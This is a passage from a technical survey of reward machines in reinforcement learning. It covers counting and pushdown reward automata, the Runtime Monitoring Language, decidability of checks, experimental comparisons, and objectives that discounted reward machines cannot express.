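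All these approximations are accurate only for the return from the first step. Suppose the paint robot can also wait. Any finite machine is in the same state after aⁱ and aʲ for some i smaller than j. If the robot then adds j blue scoops in each case and waits forever, the true rewards from then on are all 1 in one case and all 0 in the other, so the true returns are 10 and 0. The machine's rewards are the same in both cases, so its return is wrong by at least 5 in one of them. Discounting from the first day therefore helps little if a robot runs for months and should act well throughout.

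A finite automaton can still approximate a reward in which old events fade. Suppose the reward after each step is 0.9 times its previous value plus 0.1 times the latest result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). This reward can take infinitely many values, so it is not regular. But an automaton with 101 states can track the reward rounded to two decimal places after every step. Each rounding adds an error of at most 0.005, and each step shrinks the earlier errors by a tenth, so the total error never exceeds 0.05.

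### Do the lost rewards matter in practice?

Papers that propose more powerful machines motivate them with example tasks. Bester and colleagues use a grid of letters where the agent must visit A some number of times N, then B, and then C exactly N times. In another of their tasks, a robot must collect a random amount of mail, make exactly one coffee for each person who has mail, and deliver everything. Varricchione and colleagues mention recursive calls in programs, deliveries of any number of parcels, and search-and-rescue missions where the robot must return by a route it knows to be safe. In one task from *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025), the agent receives a number and must then visit a letter that many times.

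A counter with a limit is arguably enough for most of these rewards, and the papers' own experiments support this. Bester and colleagues focus on episodes of limited length and calculate the highest value that each counter can reach. Donnelly and colleagues restrict N to the numbers from 1 to 10 and choose settings with finitely many memory states. In both cases, a finite reward machine could compute the same rewards.

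Such a machine does not have to be large either. One machine can handle every N up to 10, using 11 states to count the visits to A, from 0 to 10, and another 10 to count the remaining visits to C. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a reward machine exists for each single value of N but not for all values at once, and Bester and colleagues train a separate reward machine for each N in their letter task. A comparison with ten separate machines makes reward machines look worse than they are.

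One of the tasks that Donnelly and colleagues use to illustrate non-regular rewards is regular. After some visits to A and one to B, the agent must go to C if it visited A fewer than M times, and to D otherwise. M is fixed, so a reward machine only has to count to M. Their analysis implies this, since it gives the machine's size as proportional to M.

The stronger argument for counters is convenience. In the mail task, the machine by Bester and colleagues has three non-terminal states and two counters, whatever the amount of mail. The equivalent reward machine needs a state for each combination of task stage and counter values. Bester and colleagues had to write complicated programs to generate these reward machines, and they describe the results as difficult to specify and check. The designer also has to choose the maximum number of letters in advance, because a reward machine built for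 ten letters has no correct state for an eleventh.

A limit helps much less when a task needs a list instead of a count. Suppose a delivery van holds up to eight parcels for five destinations. If the machine only has to track how many parcels are going to each destination, there are 1,287 possible loads. If it also has to track their order, for example because the driver can only reach the last parcel loaded, there are 488,281. Recursive calls and safe routes also need a list, and they are the best examples of rewards that a finite machine handles badly even with limits.

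The practical evidence for averages is mixed. Nägele and colleagues trained agents to trade 11 stock-market sector indices, using either the exact Sharpe ratio or an established approximation that adds up over time. Agents trained with the exact version achieved a higher Sharpe ratio in the training years (13.33 versus 10.51) but about the same ratio in the test years (0.51 versus 0.53). Nägele and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and expect the exact version to do better with more realistic training data. In a simulated Moon landing with random wind, penalizing the highest speed reached gave a consistently better trade-off between speed and other goals than penalizing the squared speed at every step. However, the highest speed is a maximum, so a finite automaton can approximate it by rounding speeds to a fixed list of values.

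Designers can also avoid some of these rewards by moving the memory into the environment. Suppose the rescue robot drops a numbered marker in each cell as it goes, and the state includes the markers. The robot can then find its way back by following the numbers down, and the reward for each step depends only on the markers in the current and next cells.

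## What counters and stacks add and what they cost

A designer can also give the reward machine itself a memory that grows without limit, instead of placing markers in the environment. In 2020, Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed combining reward machines with more powerful grammars, and later work has added counters, a stack or variables. These machines can compute rewards that no finite machine can, but the agent has more situations to learn about, and some of the automatic checks no longer work.

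### The Chomsky hierarchy

The Chomsky hierarchy sorts languages by the grammars that generate them. Regular languages are at the bottom. Above them are the context-free languages, which a finite automaton can recognize if it also has a stack, a list it can read and change only at one end. At the top of the hierarchy are the languages generated by unrestricted grammars. A Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory, can recognize any of these, although it may run forever on strings outside the language.

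A reward has to be a definite number at every step, so stack machines for rewards are deterministic. Deterministic stack machines recognize only some of the context-free languages. For example, they can check whether a string is a palindrome if a special symbol marks the middle, but not if the middle is unmarked. A machine with a single counter is weaker still. It can compare two counts, but it cannot check for palindromes even when the middle is marked.

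### Counting reward automata

A counting reward automaton (CRA), as Bester and colleagues define it, is a reward machine with k counters, each holding a non-negative whole number. At each step, the machine's current state, the current events and which counters are zero determine the next state, the change to each counter and the reward function for that step. The machine can also make silent moves, which read no events.

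One counter is enough for the paint robot, which earns a reward of 1 whenever it has added equal numbers of white scoops (A) and blue scoops (C). Each entry below gives the next state, any change to the counter, and the reward.

| State | Counter | On A | On C |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal (start) | zero | white ahead; 0 | blue ahead; 0 |
| white ahead | zero | white ahead, add 1; 0 | equal; **1** |
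| white ahead | above zero | white ahead, add 1; 0 | white ahead, subtract 1; 0 |
| blue ahead | zero | equal; **1** | blue ahead, add 1; 0 |
| blue ahead | above zero | blue ahead, subtract 1; 0 | blue ahead, add 1; 0 |

The counter holds the lead minus one, because the machine tests the counter for zero before updating it. If white is ahead and the counter is zero, white leads by one scoop, so a blue scoop makes the counts equal.

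An ordinary reward machine is a CRA that never changes its counters. With two counters, a CRA can simulate any computer program. A counter can store a list of digits as one number, and the machine can multiply that number by 10 if it repeatedly subtracts 1 from one counter and adds 10 to the other. Marvin Minsky used encodings of this kind to prove that a machine with two counters is as powerful as a Turing machine.

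Bester and colleagues conclude that CRAs can model any reward that an unrestricted grammar can describe. But for some of these grammars, the machine would make silent moves forever on certain histories and never output a reward. The title of Bester's 2024 thesis refers to the narrower class of "decidable formal languages", for which some program always finishes and answers whether a given string is in the language.

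### Pushdown reward machines

Varricchione and colleagues introduced the pushdown reward machine (pdRM), which has one stack instead of counters. The machine's state, the current events and the top stack symbol determine the reward, the next state and the string of symbols that replaces the top symbol.

The pdRM for finding a treasure and returning by the same route has four states: searching, returning, failure and success. While the agent searches, the machine pushes each move onto the stack. After the moves up, up and right, the stack holds right, up, up from top to bottom. On the way back, the machine removes the top symbol at each step and checks that the agent has made the opposite move. A wrong move earns −1, and reaching the start correctly earns 1.

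In an appendix, Varricchione and colleagues show how to turn any one-counter CRA into a pdRM. The stack holds one symbol for each unit on the counter, above a symbol that marks the bottom. Subtracting 3 takes three silent moves, because the machine can remove only one symbol at a time.

*Recursive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the stack in the environment instead. Several MDPs can call one another like procedures in a program, and the stack records the unfinished calls. The paper names context-free reward machines as an application, but Varricchione and colleagues note that a formal connection to pdRMs has yet to be worked out.

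### The Runtime Monitoring Language

The Runtime Monitoring Language (RML) is used to check a system's behaviour while it runs. Its formulas can store values from events in variables. For example, a formula can require an agent that has moved north by a distance y to move south by y next. After each event, the monitor rewrites the formula into one that describes what may still happen, much as a planner does with $FLTL. It also reports whether the formula is true for good, true for now, false for now or false for good. Donnelly and colleagues turn these verdicts into rewards and include the current formula in the agent's state. They can also add a reward each time the formula changes.

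RML contains all the operators of regular expressions, so it can describe every regular reward. It can also compare counts. Donnelly and colleagues leave open exactly which languages RML can describe and which questions about its formulas an algorithm can answer.

Donnelly and colleagues' main experiment shows why variables are convenient. The agent sees a number N from 1 to 10 and must then visit B, then C, and then visit D N times. The RML agent learned the task for every N. The CRA agents failed for N above 3 because they had been given events only for the numbers 1 to 3. Defining more events would have fixed this but made the definition longer. For N up to 3, the RML agent learned faster than a CRA agent with plain Q-learning but slower than one with counterfactual updates.

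Another of their comparisons understates what CRAs can do. In the task where the agent must go to C if it visited A fewer than M times and to D otherwise, a CRA needs only one counter and the same number of states for every M. They argue that it needs about M states or M counters because it can only test whether a counter is zero, but that test is enough if the machine counts down. It adds M − 1 to the counter at the first visit to A and subtracts 1 at each later visit until the counter reaches zero. When the agent reaches B after at least one visit to A, the counter is zero exactly when there were M or more visits.

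### An infinite product MDP

To make the reward Markovian, the agent's state has to include the counter values or the stack contents as well as the machine state. For the paint robot, the product MDP then has infinitely many states, because one colour can be ahead by any number of scoops.

An infinite product still has well-defined optimal values. Varricchione and colleagues note that value iteration with discounting converges in theory because the rewards remain bounded. But no program can store a separate value for each of infinitely many states, and the convergence guarantee for tabular Q-learning no longer applies.

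Bester and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting episode length. If an episode has at most 100 steps and no step adds more than 1 to a counter, each counter has at most 101 possible values. Two counters then have up to 10,201 combinations, and a machine with three states has up to 30,603 configurations for each environment state. Their counterfactual method updates all of these after every step, unless the program keeps a list of the counter values it has seen and updates only those.

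### Which checks still work

A question is decidable if some algorithm always answers it correctly. For ordinary reward machines, a search through pairs of states decides all the questions in this table.

| Machine | Do two machines give the same rewards? | Can a rewarded history break a regular safety rule? | Does one machine reward every history that another rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | decidable | decidable | decidable |
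| CRA with one counter | decidable | decidable | undecidable |
| pdRM | decidable | decidable | undecidable |
| CRA with two or more counters | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

A CRA with two counters can simulate any program, so a general method for comparing such CRAs would solve the halting problem, as would a general method for comparing reward programs. If episodes have a fixed maximum length, a program can still compare the CRAs on every history up to that length.

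Géraud Sénizergues proved in 1997 that equivalence of deterministic pushdown automata is decidable, which had been an open question for decades. The known bounds on the running time are enormous, so this is little help in practice. One-counter machines are much easier to compare. If two of them differ, they differ on some history whose length is polynomial in their size. Mathew, Penelle and Sreejith use this earlier result in *Learning Deterministic One-Counter Automata in Polynomial Time* (2025). In *Learning Real-Time One-Counter Automata Using Polynomially Many Queries* (2024), the same researchers prove that the check is significantly faster if both machines always have the same counter value.

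The vase check also works for a pdRM, because a two-state safety automaton can run alongside the pdRM without a second stack, and an algorithm can decide whether a one-stack machine ever reaches a given kind of step.

The question in the last column, called inclusion, is undecidable even with one counter per machine. Each run of a two-counter program can be written as a list of instructions, including the results of its tests for zero. Machine 1 rewards a list if it follows the program to a halt and its test results are correct for the first counter. Machine 2 rewards every list except those whose test results are correct for the second counter. Each machine needs only one counter. If the program halts, its run earns a reward from machine 1 but not from machine 2. If it never halts, machine 2 rewards every list that machine 1 rewards. An algorithm for inclusion would therefore solve the halting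 problem.

This means that no general program can confirm that a new pdRM rewards only histories that the old one also rewarded.

### How much the agent has to learn

Varricchione and colleagues calculate how many stack contents are possible in an episode of n steps. Suppose each move pushes at most m symbols, and at most e silent moves in a row push symbols. The stack then never holds more than L = nm(e + 1) symbols. If Γ is the stack alphabet and |Γ| its size, there are at most

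1 + |Γ| + |Γ|² + … + |Γ|ᴸ

possible stacks. With two or more symbols, this grows exponentially with n. With only one symbol, the stack works like a counter and has just L + 1 possible contents.

The agent's policy may not need to see the whole stack. A *k-policy* sees only the top k symbols, and the number of combinations it has to distinguish is of order |Γ|ᵏ, however long the episode is. For the treasure maze, where the stack holds four directions and L = n, the numbers are:

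| Steps | Whole stack | Top two symbols | Top symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,365 | 21 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,398,101 | 21 | 5 |
| 20 | about 1.5 trillion | 21 | 5 |

A CRA can encode the stack in its counters, so it needs at most about as many counter combinations as the stack has possible contents. For some tasks, such as recognizing marked palindromes, it cannot use many fewer. A marked palindrome is a string of 0s and 1s followed by a mark and then the same symbols in reverse. Two different strings v and w of the same length must leave the machine in different configurations before the mark, because the mark followed by v in reverse completes a palindrome after v but not after w. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n and only a fixed number of machine states, so the number of counter combinations must grow at least in proportion to 2ⁿ.

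This bound applies to a machine that handles episodes of any length. If the designer knows that the episode ends at step n, the machine can stop recording about halfway, since too few steps would remain to complete a longer palindrome. The number of combinations is then of order 2^(n/2), which is still exponential.

Any correct machine, including a pdRM, must distinguish the same histories, so a stack does not reduce the memory that the reward requires. The savings come from hiding most of that memory from the policy. A designer could do something similar with a CRA, for example by storing the route as a base-4 number and showing the agent only its last digit. The published experiments compare k-policies only with CRA agents that see the full value of every counter.

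### When the top of the stack is enough

In the treasure maze, the top symbol gives the agent's next direction, and the symbols below it matter only later. Varricchione and colleagues give a general test for whether the top k symbols are enough. It runs value iteration on the product MDP and groups the product states that share the environment state, the machine state and the top k symbols. If all states in each group have the same value and optimal actions, hiding the rest of the stack does not reduce the reward the agent can expect. If the product is infinite, the designer first has to limit the height of the stack.

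The test is stricter than necessary. Suppose the agent is in the same cell with the same top symbol on two trips, with three steps left to retrace on one and five on the other. Discounting makes the values differ, but the correct next move is the same. A k-policy can match the best policy from every product state exactly when the states in each group share an optimal action.

This condition sometimes fails. If the stack lists rooms to clean and each room requires different supplies, an agent that sees only the next room will make extra trips to the storage room. Varricchione and colleagues measured such a loss in a small task called PaintWorld. There are one to five paint stains, the stack holds one symbol for each, and asking for i units of soap incurs a penalty of i/(i + 1). An agent that sees only the top symbol cannot tell how many stains there are, so its best choice is to ask for five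 units every time, for a penalty of 0.83. If each number of stains is equally likely, asking for the right amount would bring an average penalty of 0.71. Of five agents that saw from one to five symbols, those that saw more did better, and only the agent that saw all five was optimal.

### Experiments with counters and stacks

Bester and colleagues report that CRAs gain expressive power without becoming more complicated, and that agents using them need less experience than agents using reward machines. In LetterEnv, a grid of letters, the CRA agent needed fewer total steps over 40 runs than agents with a separate reward machine for each number of visits, because it learned all the tasks at once. On a mail delivery task that required no counting, the two performed about equally well.

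These results do not show how a large memory affects learning, because the counts in these tasks were low. The number of machine states stays small, but the agent has to learn about every combination of counter values. Varricchione and colleagues compared CRAs with pdRMs on tasks with both small and large memories.

Their version of LetterEnv needs only a small memory. Each time the agent visits A, the letter changes to B with probability ½. After reaching B, the agent must visit C as many times as it visited A. Four of six agents learned this task well: the CRA agent with counterfactual updates, the pdRM agent that saw only the top symbol, and two pdRM agents with counterfactual updates. The other two, a CRA agent and a full-stack pdRM agent that both used plain Q-learning, improved only towards the end of training. The CRA was therefore competitive here when combined with counterfactual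 updates.

The treasure mazes need a much larger memory. Varricchione and colleagues trained the same six kinds of agent on grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells, and limited both the steps and the computing time for each episode.

| Agent | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pdRM, top symbol only | learned | learned | learned |
| pdRM, whole stack | learned | failed | failed |
| pdRM with counterfactual updates, either view | learned | ran out of time | ran out of time |
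| CRA, plain Q-learning | learned | failed | failed |
| CRA with counterfactual updates | failed | failed | failed |

The mazes show that counters can make a task much harder to learn, but part of the difficulty was computing time. The CRA stored the route as a number in base 4. At step 10, it might have to add about 3.1 million to a counter, which took about 786,000 operations because it added 4 at a time. Varricchione and colleagues think that episodes in the larger mazes ended early for this reason. The results therefore do not show how much experience a CRA agent would need with unlimited computing time. The full-stack pdRM agent is better evidence of the extra experience needed, since it avoided the slow arithmetic and still failed in the larger mazes.

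Counterfactual updates helped when there were few different stacks. In a delivery task on a 20 × 20 grid, the stack held a list of eight kinds of place to visit. An agent that saw the whole stack learned the task with counterfactual updates but never with plain Q-learning. Agents trained with these updates on four deliveries could also complete eight.

WaterWorld is a continuous environment with moving balls. The agent first touches eight balls numbered 2 to 9, and the pdRM pushes "even" or "odd" onto the stack each time. The agent must then work through the stack from the top, touching one ball for "even" and another for "odd". Varricchione and colleagues trained a PPO agent that saw the pdRM's state and top stack symbol, and two PPO agents without the pdRM, one of which was recurrent and so had a neural memory.

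On a 17 × 17 map, the pdRM agent learned very quickly. The recurrent agent improved considerably, but its results still varied widely at the end of training. Plain PPO improved only late. On a 20 × 20 map, only the pdRM agent learned the task, and it succeeded consistently from the 20th training episode.

This is strong evidence that giving the agent the right memory helps, but not that the memory has to be a stack. The stack never holds more than eight symbols, so an ordinary reward machine with fewer than 800 states could store the same information and show the agent the same top symbol. The pdRM's advantage over such a machine is that its description is much shorter.

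### Learning counters and stacks from data

In all these experiments, a designer supplied the machine. Varricchione and colleagues leave the automatic construction of pdRMs to future work and suggest starting from the grammars that programmers use to parse code. The noise-tolerant method that Parac and colleagues published in November 2026 still learns only finite machines.

Automata theory offers algorithms for learning machines with one counter. Mathew and colleagues (2025) give the first that runs in polynomial time, OL\*. It uses L\* to learn a DFA that is correct for all strings up to a certain length, then looks for a pattern in which the same machine state recurs with steadily increasing counter values, and uses this pattern to build a machine with a counter. The result may be larger than the smallest possible machine, but only by a polynomial factor. Their 2024 method instead looks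 for a smallest machine among those with the same counter values as the target. Finding such a machine cannot be done in polynomial time unless P = NP, so the method uses a constraint solver.

OL\* needs a teacher who answers each wrong guess with the shortest counterexample. An agent that acts as its own teacher would have to rule out every shorter history first, and the number of histories grows exponentially with length.

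*Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms* (Guha, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns from stored examples but needs the counter value after every prefix. The method marks each symbol with whether the counter was zero before it, then merges states much as for a DFA. A version that can also query a teacher was tested on random automata in which each symbol always changes the counter in the same way. It learned most of those with up to 60 states and nearly half of those with 100, while an earlier method failed on most with more than 20.

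An agent normally sees rewards but not counter values. If the designer specifies that each visit to A adds 1 and each visit to C subtracts 1, the agent can calculate the counter's value and only has to learn the states. Guha and colleagues did not test their method on rewards.

A finite set of histories cannot prove that a reward needs a counter, because some finite automaton always fits the data. On histories of up to 44 steps, the paint robot's 45-state cyclic counter and its three-state CRA are equally correct. A learner that compares only the number of states would choose the CRA, but it would also need a rule for how many states a counter must save to justify using one.

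## Objectives that discounted reward machines cannot express

Counters and stacks let a reward machine compute more rewards, but some objectives still cannot be expressed. For example, an agent needs no memory to follow the instruction "leave the room eventually". But discounting prevents any reward machine, even one with a counter or a stack, from ranking all policies by how likely they are to satisfy it. Other objectives cannot be expressed because the agent maximizes an average over many possible runs.

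### From rewards to rankings

An objective ranks policies from better to worse, possibly with ties. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares the rankings that 17 formalisms for specifying objectives can produce. One formalism can express another if, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, it can produce every ranking the other can.

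Making the desired policy optimal is a weaker requirement than ranking all policies correctly, and Markovian rewards can nearly always meet it. Skalse and Abate (2023) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markovian reward can make any deterministic policy optimal if the policy depends only on the current state. For example, the reward can be 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for all others. But agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so a reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly.

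Reward machines are strictly more expressive than Markovian rewards and strictly less expressive than arbitrary functions that assign a number to each trajectory (a complete infinite run). A Markovian reward is a reward machine with a single state. Every reward machine defines a function of trajectories, because a trajectory determines every reward and therefore the discounted sum. Subramani and colleagues describe arbitrary functions of trajectories as generally intractable to optimize.

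In the corridor, a reward machine with one bit of memory can make choosing by a fair coin flip better than both "always left" and "always right", which no Markovian reward can do. Suppose the agent goes left from the hall with probability p and always comes straight back from either end. Under the coffee rule, its expected return is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. Under a Markovian reward, each round trip to the left earns a fixed amount A and each round trip to the right a fixed amount B, so the expected return is proportional to pA + (1 − p)B. This is linear in p, so the fair coin earns exactly the average of "always left" and "always right" and cannot beat both.

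### Eventually leaving the room

Suppose an agent leaves a room with probability ε at each step and never returns. If it receives a reward of 1 for leaving, its expected return is ε / (1 − γ(1 − ε)). The table uses γ = 0.99.

| Chance of leaving per step | Discounted value | Probability of eventually leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 1 |
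| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The discounted value falls gradually to 0, while the probability of leaving jumps from 1 to 0. Subramani and colleagues prove that no reward machine can produce such a jump, because a small enough change in the policy always has a small effect on the discounted value. If rewards are bounded, discounting makes those after the first n steps negligible for large n. The expected rewards in the first n steps are sums of products of the policy's action probabilities, so a small enough change in the policy changes them only slightly.

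This means a discounted reward machine can match neither the exact values nor the ranking of policies. "Leave eventually" ranks all policies with ε > 0 equally and ε = 0 below them. A reward machine that gives every policy with ε > 0 the same value must also give that value to ε = 0, so it ranks staying forever as highly as leaving.

The argument applies to machines with any number of states, including those with counters or stacks, as long as the rewards are bounded. A machine with unbounded rewards could count the steps and cancel the discount by giving a reward of 1/γᵗ for leaving after waiting t steps. With γ = 0.99, the reward after 1,000 steps would have to be about 23,000.

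With a discount factor closer to 1, the same problem occurs at smaller leaving probabilities. When γ = 0.9999, a leaving probability of 0.001 gives a value of 0.91, but one of 0.00001 gives only 0.09.

Averaging the rewards works better than discounting them. If the agent receives 1 for every step outside the room, its long-run average reward is 1 for every ε > 0 and 0 for ε = 0. This reward is Markovian, so the limitation comes from discounting, not from finite memory. But anything that affects only the beginning of a run leaves the long-run average unchanged, so neither formalism can replace the other.

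In this room, discounting does not change the best policy, since leaving at once is optimal either way. But suppose the agent must choose between two exits. One takes 300 steps and always works. The other works immediately with probability 0.1 and otherwise traps the agent forever. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for leaving gives the slow exit a value of about 0.05 and the risky one 0.1, so the agent chooses the risky exit even though it usually fails.

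### Sets of acceptable policies

A designer may want to specify only which policies are acceptable. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that Markovian rewards cannot capture some tasks of this kind, or some rankings of policies or trajectories. It also gives polynomial-time algorithms that construct a suitable Markovian reward or determine that none exists.

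Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms and turns on a red or a blue lamp in each. A policy is acceptable if it always uses different colours in the two rooms. Under a Markovian reward, each choice of colour in each room contributes a fixed amount to the return. The values of red–blue and blue–red therefore add up to the same total as those of red–red and blue–blue, so the two acceptable policies cannot both have higher values than the two unacceptable ones.

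A machine with two states fixes this by remembering the colour in the first room and giving a reward in the second room if the colour there is different. More generally, in a deterministic environment with |S| states, a large enough machine can rank the deterministic policies on those states in any order that treats policies with identical behaviour as equal. This is possible because any two policies that ever behave differently do so within |S| steps, so a machine that stores those steps can assign any reward to each behaviour.

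Chance can make the same task impossible to express again. Suppose a coin flip places the agent in one of the two rooms, where it turns on one lamp before the episode ends. No single run contains both choices, so a reward machine cannot compare them. Each policy's value is the average of one number for each room, and the two sums are equal as before. Even an arbitrary function of trajectories cannot separate the acceptable policies from the others, because taking expectations means scoring each run separately and then averaging the scores.

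### Aversion to risk

An agent that maximizes expected return prefers a 50% chance of earning 11 to a certain 5, because the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model risk aversion by applying a concave function, which flattens as its input grows, to the total. Skalse and Abate show that Markovian rewards cannot reproduce this. If two Markovian rewards with a discount factor of at least 0.5 rank all sequences of states and actions in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. This rules out the standard risk-averse functions, including logarithms and square roots, although a Markovian reward may still work in an environment where many sequences cannot occur.

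The right choice can depend on what the agent has already earned. Suppose the aim is to maximize the expected square root of the total undiscounted reward, and the agent must choose between a certain 5 and a gamble that gives 0 or 11 with equal probability. An agent with nothing so far should take the certain 5, because √5 ≈ 2.24 while the gamble gives ½√11 ≈ 1.66. An agent that already has 100 should gamble, because ½(√100 + √111) ≈ 10.27 is slightly more than √105 ≈ 10.25.

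A reward machine can avoid this failure if its states track the total, because it can then give the increase in the square root as the reward at each step. If there are only finitely many possible totals, a finite machine is enough. Otherwise the exact reward may need unlimited memory, as it did for the squared number of parcels. For a smooth function of the discounted return, a finite machine can approximate the objective as closely as desired, because late rewards hardly change the return.

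### Several rewards at once

An agent may have several rewards with expected returns J₁, J₂ and so on. Skalse and Abate consider four ways of combining them:

- maximize J₁ and use J₂ only to break ties;
- maximize the smallest of the returns;
- maximize the number of returns that reach given thresholds;
- maximize J₂ among policies for which J₁ reaches a threshold, and otherwise maximize J₁.

A Markovian reward can provably express a combination of returns only if the combination ranks policies the same way as a weighted sum of those returns. Apart from degenerate cases, none of the four combinations does.

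Adding states to a reward machine generally does not let it express the objective of maximizing the smaller of two expected returns. Suppose an agent makes a single choice, fetching coffee with probability p and mail otherwise. One reward is 1 for coffee and the other is 1 for mail, so the expected returns are p and 1 − p. To maximize the smaller one, the agent should flip a fair coin. But a reward machine assigns a fixed value to each run, so the policy's expected value is linear in p, and a fair coin can be optimal only if every other p is too.

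Subramani and colleagues give a similar example in which an outcome should happen with probability at least 0.5, and any higher probability is no better. The value would have to be flat above 0.5 and lower below it, but expected reward changes linearly with the probability. Both limitations come from taking expectations, so more memory cannot help. Although a machine can compare two totals within a single run, it cannot compare two averages over all runs.

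An objective that uses J₂ only to break ties in J₁ can be inexpressible for a more basic reason. If J₁ and J₂ can each vary continuously and independently, no assignment of real numbers to policies produces this ranking. Each value of J₁ would need its own interval of numbers to rank policies by J₂. These intervals could not overlap, so each would contain a different rational number. This is impossible because there are uncountably many values of J₁ but only countably many rational numbers.

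For finitely many policies, a large enough weight on J₁ gives the right order. But the necessary weight depends on the environment, so a designer who does not know the environment can't be sure of choosing a large enough one.

### What the agent could have done

Skalse and Abate call a task *modal* if its reward depends on what is possible as well as on what happens. Their example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state." The agent doesn't have to return, but it must not lose the ability to. They suggest such instructions could make agents more robust, for example by keeping them away from states where a small simulator error could hide a danger.

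An ordinary Markovian reward can express a modal task in any one known environment. The designer can work out which states the agent can get back from and penalize the others. But no single Markovian reward works in every environment, unless what is possible makes no difference to the ranking.

Adding machine states does not make it possible to express the instruction "always remain able to return". Suppose an agent walks through a door and stays on the other side. In one building the door still opens from that side, and in another it has locked. The agent's history is identical in both buildings, so a reward machine gives the same rewards, although the agent has broken the instruction only in the second. The limitation comes from making the reward depend only on the history, not from finite memory, discounting or expectations, so even unlimited memory would not help. A one-state machine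 is enough if the labelling function outputs "return is possible" as an event, but providing that label requires someone to know the environment well enough.

### When policies have memory too

Subramani and colleagues rank only stationary policies, which choose actions based on the current environment state alone. An agent with a reward machine also uses the machine state, so the ranking leaves out the policies that reward machines are designed for. In the corridor, the best policy that uses the machine state earns more than twice as much as the best stationary one.

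If a formalism cannot rank the stationary policies in some order, it also cannot rank a larger set of policies in a way that keeps the stationary ones in that order. For the larger set, reward machines still fall between Markovian rewards and functions of trajectories in expressive power. However, a reward that ranks the stationary policies correctly may rank other policies incorrectly.

Suppose the agent chooses between coffee and mail at every step, with γ = 0.9, and the aim is still to maximize the smaller expected return. A machine that gives a reward of 1 for each switch ranks the stationary policies correctly, because each policy's value is proportional to p(1 − p). The table adds two policies with memory.

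| Policy | Coffee return | Mail return | Reward for switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a fair coin at every step | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Flip once and repeat that choice forever | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Alternate, starting with coffee | 5.26 | 4.74 | 9 |

The machine ranks alternating highest, although its smaller return is the lowest of the three.

The first two policies take each action equally often in expectation at every step, so they have the same *occupancy measure*, the expected discounted number of times each transition occurs. Objectives based on occupancy measures therefore cannot separate them, although the reward machine does. This differs from the comparison by Subramani and colleagues for stationary policies, where such objectives can express every ranking that a reward machine can.

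### Judging infinite runs

An objective can classify each infinite run as a success or a failure instead of adding up rewards, and the agent then maximizes its probability of success. Such an objective is *omega-regular* if a finite automaton can recognize the successful runs. Linear temporal logic (LTL) on infinite runs expresses omega-regular objectives, unlike the version for finite histories described earlier.

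Because an infinite run has no last step at which to check for an accepting state, a *Büchi automaton* accepts a run if it can take accepting transitions infinitely often while reading it. The two-state coffee machine becomes a Büchi automaton for "keep delivering coffee forever" if we drop its rewards and mark the delivery transition as accepting. An agent that goes directly back and forth succeeds with probability 1, and so does one that flips a fair coin in the hall. An agent that always goes left succeeds with probability 0. The automaton has the same two states as before, but acceptance doesn't depend on how quickly the deliveries happen.

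Subramani and colleagues point out that LTL cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment, because each policy either satisfies the formula or does not. A reward machine can rank them by giving each a different amount of reward.

*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) combines reward machines with omega-regular objectives. Its machine is a reward machine with some transitions marked as accepting. The agent must first maximize its probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often. Among the policies that achieve this maximum, it then maximizes the discounted reward.

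A motivating example is a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office. A dangling wire blocks the side between rooms A and B. The robot can walk the other three sides and back, or it can try to fix the wire. The attempt destroys the robot with probability 1/5 and otherwise lets it walk in a loop. The robot receives a reward for each completed round.

Suppose each side takes five steps, the repair takes no time, the reward is 1 per round and γ = 0.99. The safe route has a value of about 2.87 and the risky one about 3.63, so the robot tries to fix the wire. It does so mainly because it maximizes an expected sum of rewards, not the probability of patrolling forever. Hahn and colleagues object that reward machines discount future rewards and so have an effectively finite horizon, but the risky route also earns more on average without discounting. The safe robot completes one round per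 six sides, or 0.17 rounds per side, while the risky robot averages 0.8/4 = 0.20, even counting the runs in which it is destroyed.

A penalty of 4 for destroying the robot would make the safe route slightly better. But if the chance of destruction were 1% instead of 20%, the robot would take the risk despite the penalty. If the repeated patrol is specified as an omega-regular objective, the robot chooses the safe route however small the risk is.

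When the infinite objective comes first, there may be no best policy. Hahn and colleagues give an example with two actions, a and b, where a earns 1, b earns 0, and the agent must choose b infinitely often. With γ = 0.99, an agent that chooses a for 917 steps and b forever after gets a return within 0.01 of the maximum of 100. Delaying b further always raises the return slightly, but never choosing b violates the objective. An omega-regular objective therefore does little to prevent delay.

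Hahn and colleagues learn near-optimal policies by translating the problem into ordinary rewards in two phases. In the first, the agent collects the machine's rewards without discounting and moves to the second phase with probability 1 − γ at each step, which has the same effect on the expected return as discounting. In the second phase, the machine's rewards stop, and each accepting transition has a small chance of ending the run with a large bonus. If the bonus is large enough and the chance small enough, Q-learning can find a policy that gives priority to the infinite objective.

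They tested this on nine tasks whose product MDPs had between 6 and 1,254 states, and checked the learned values with exact calculations. The patrol with the dangling wire took 350,000 episodes and 165 seconds. However, the right bonus depends on the environment, including how much worse the second-best policy is at achieving the infinite objective. A learner does not know this in advance.

### What discounting buys

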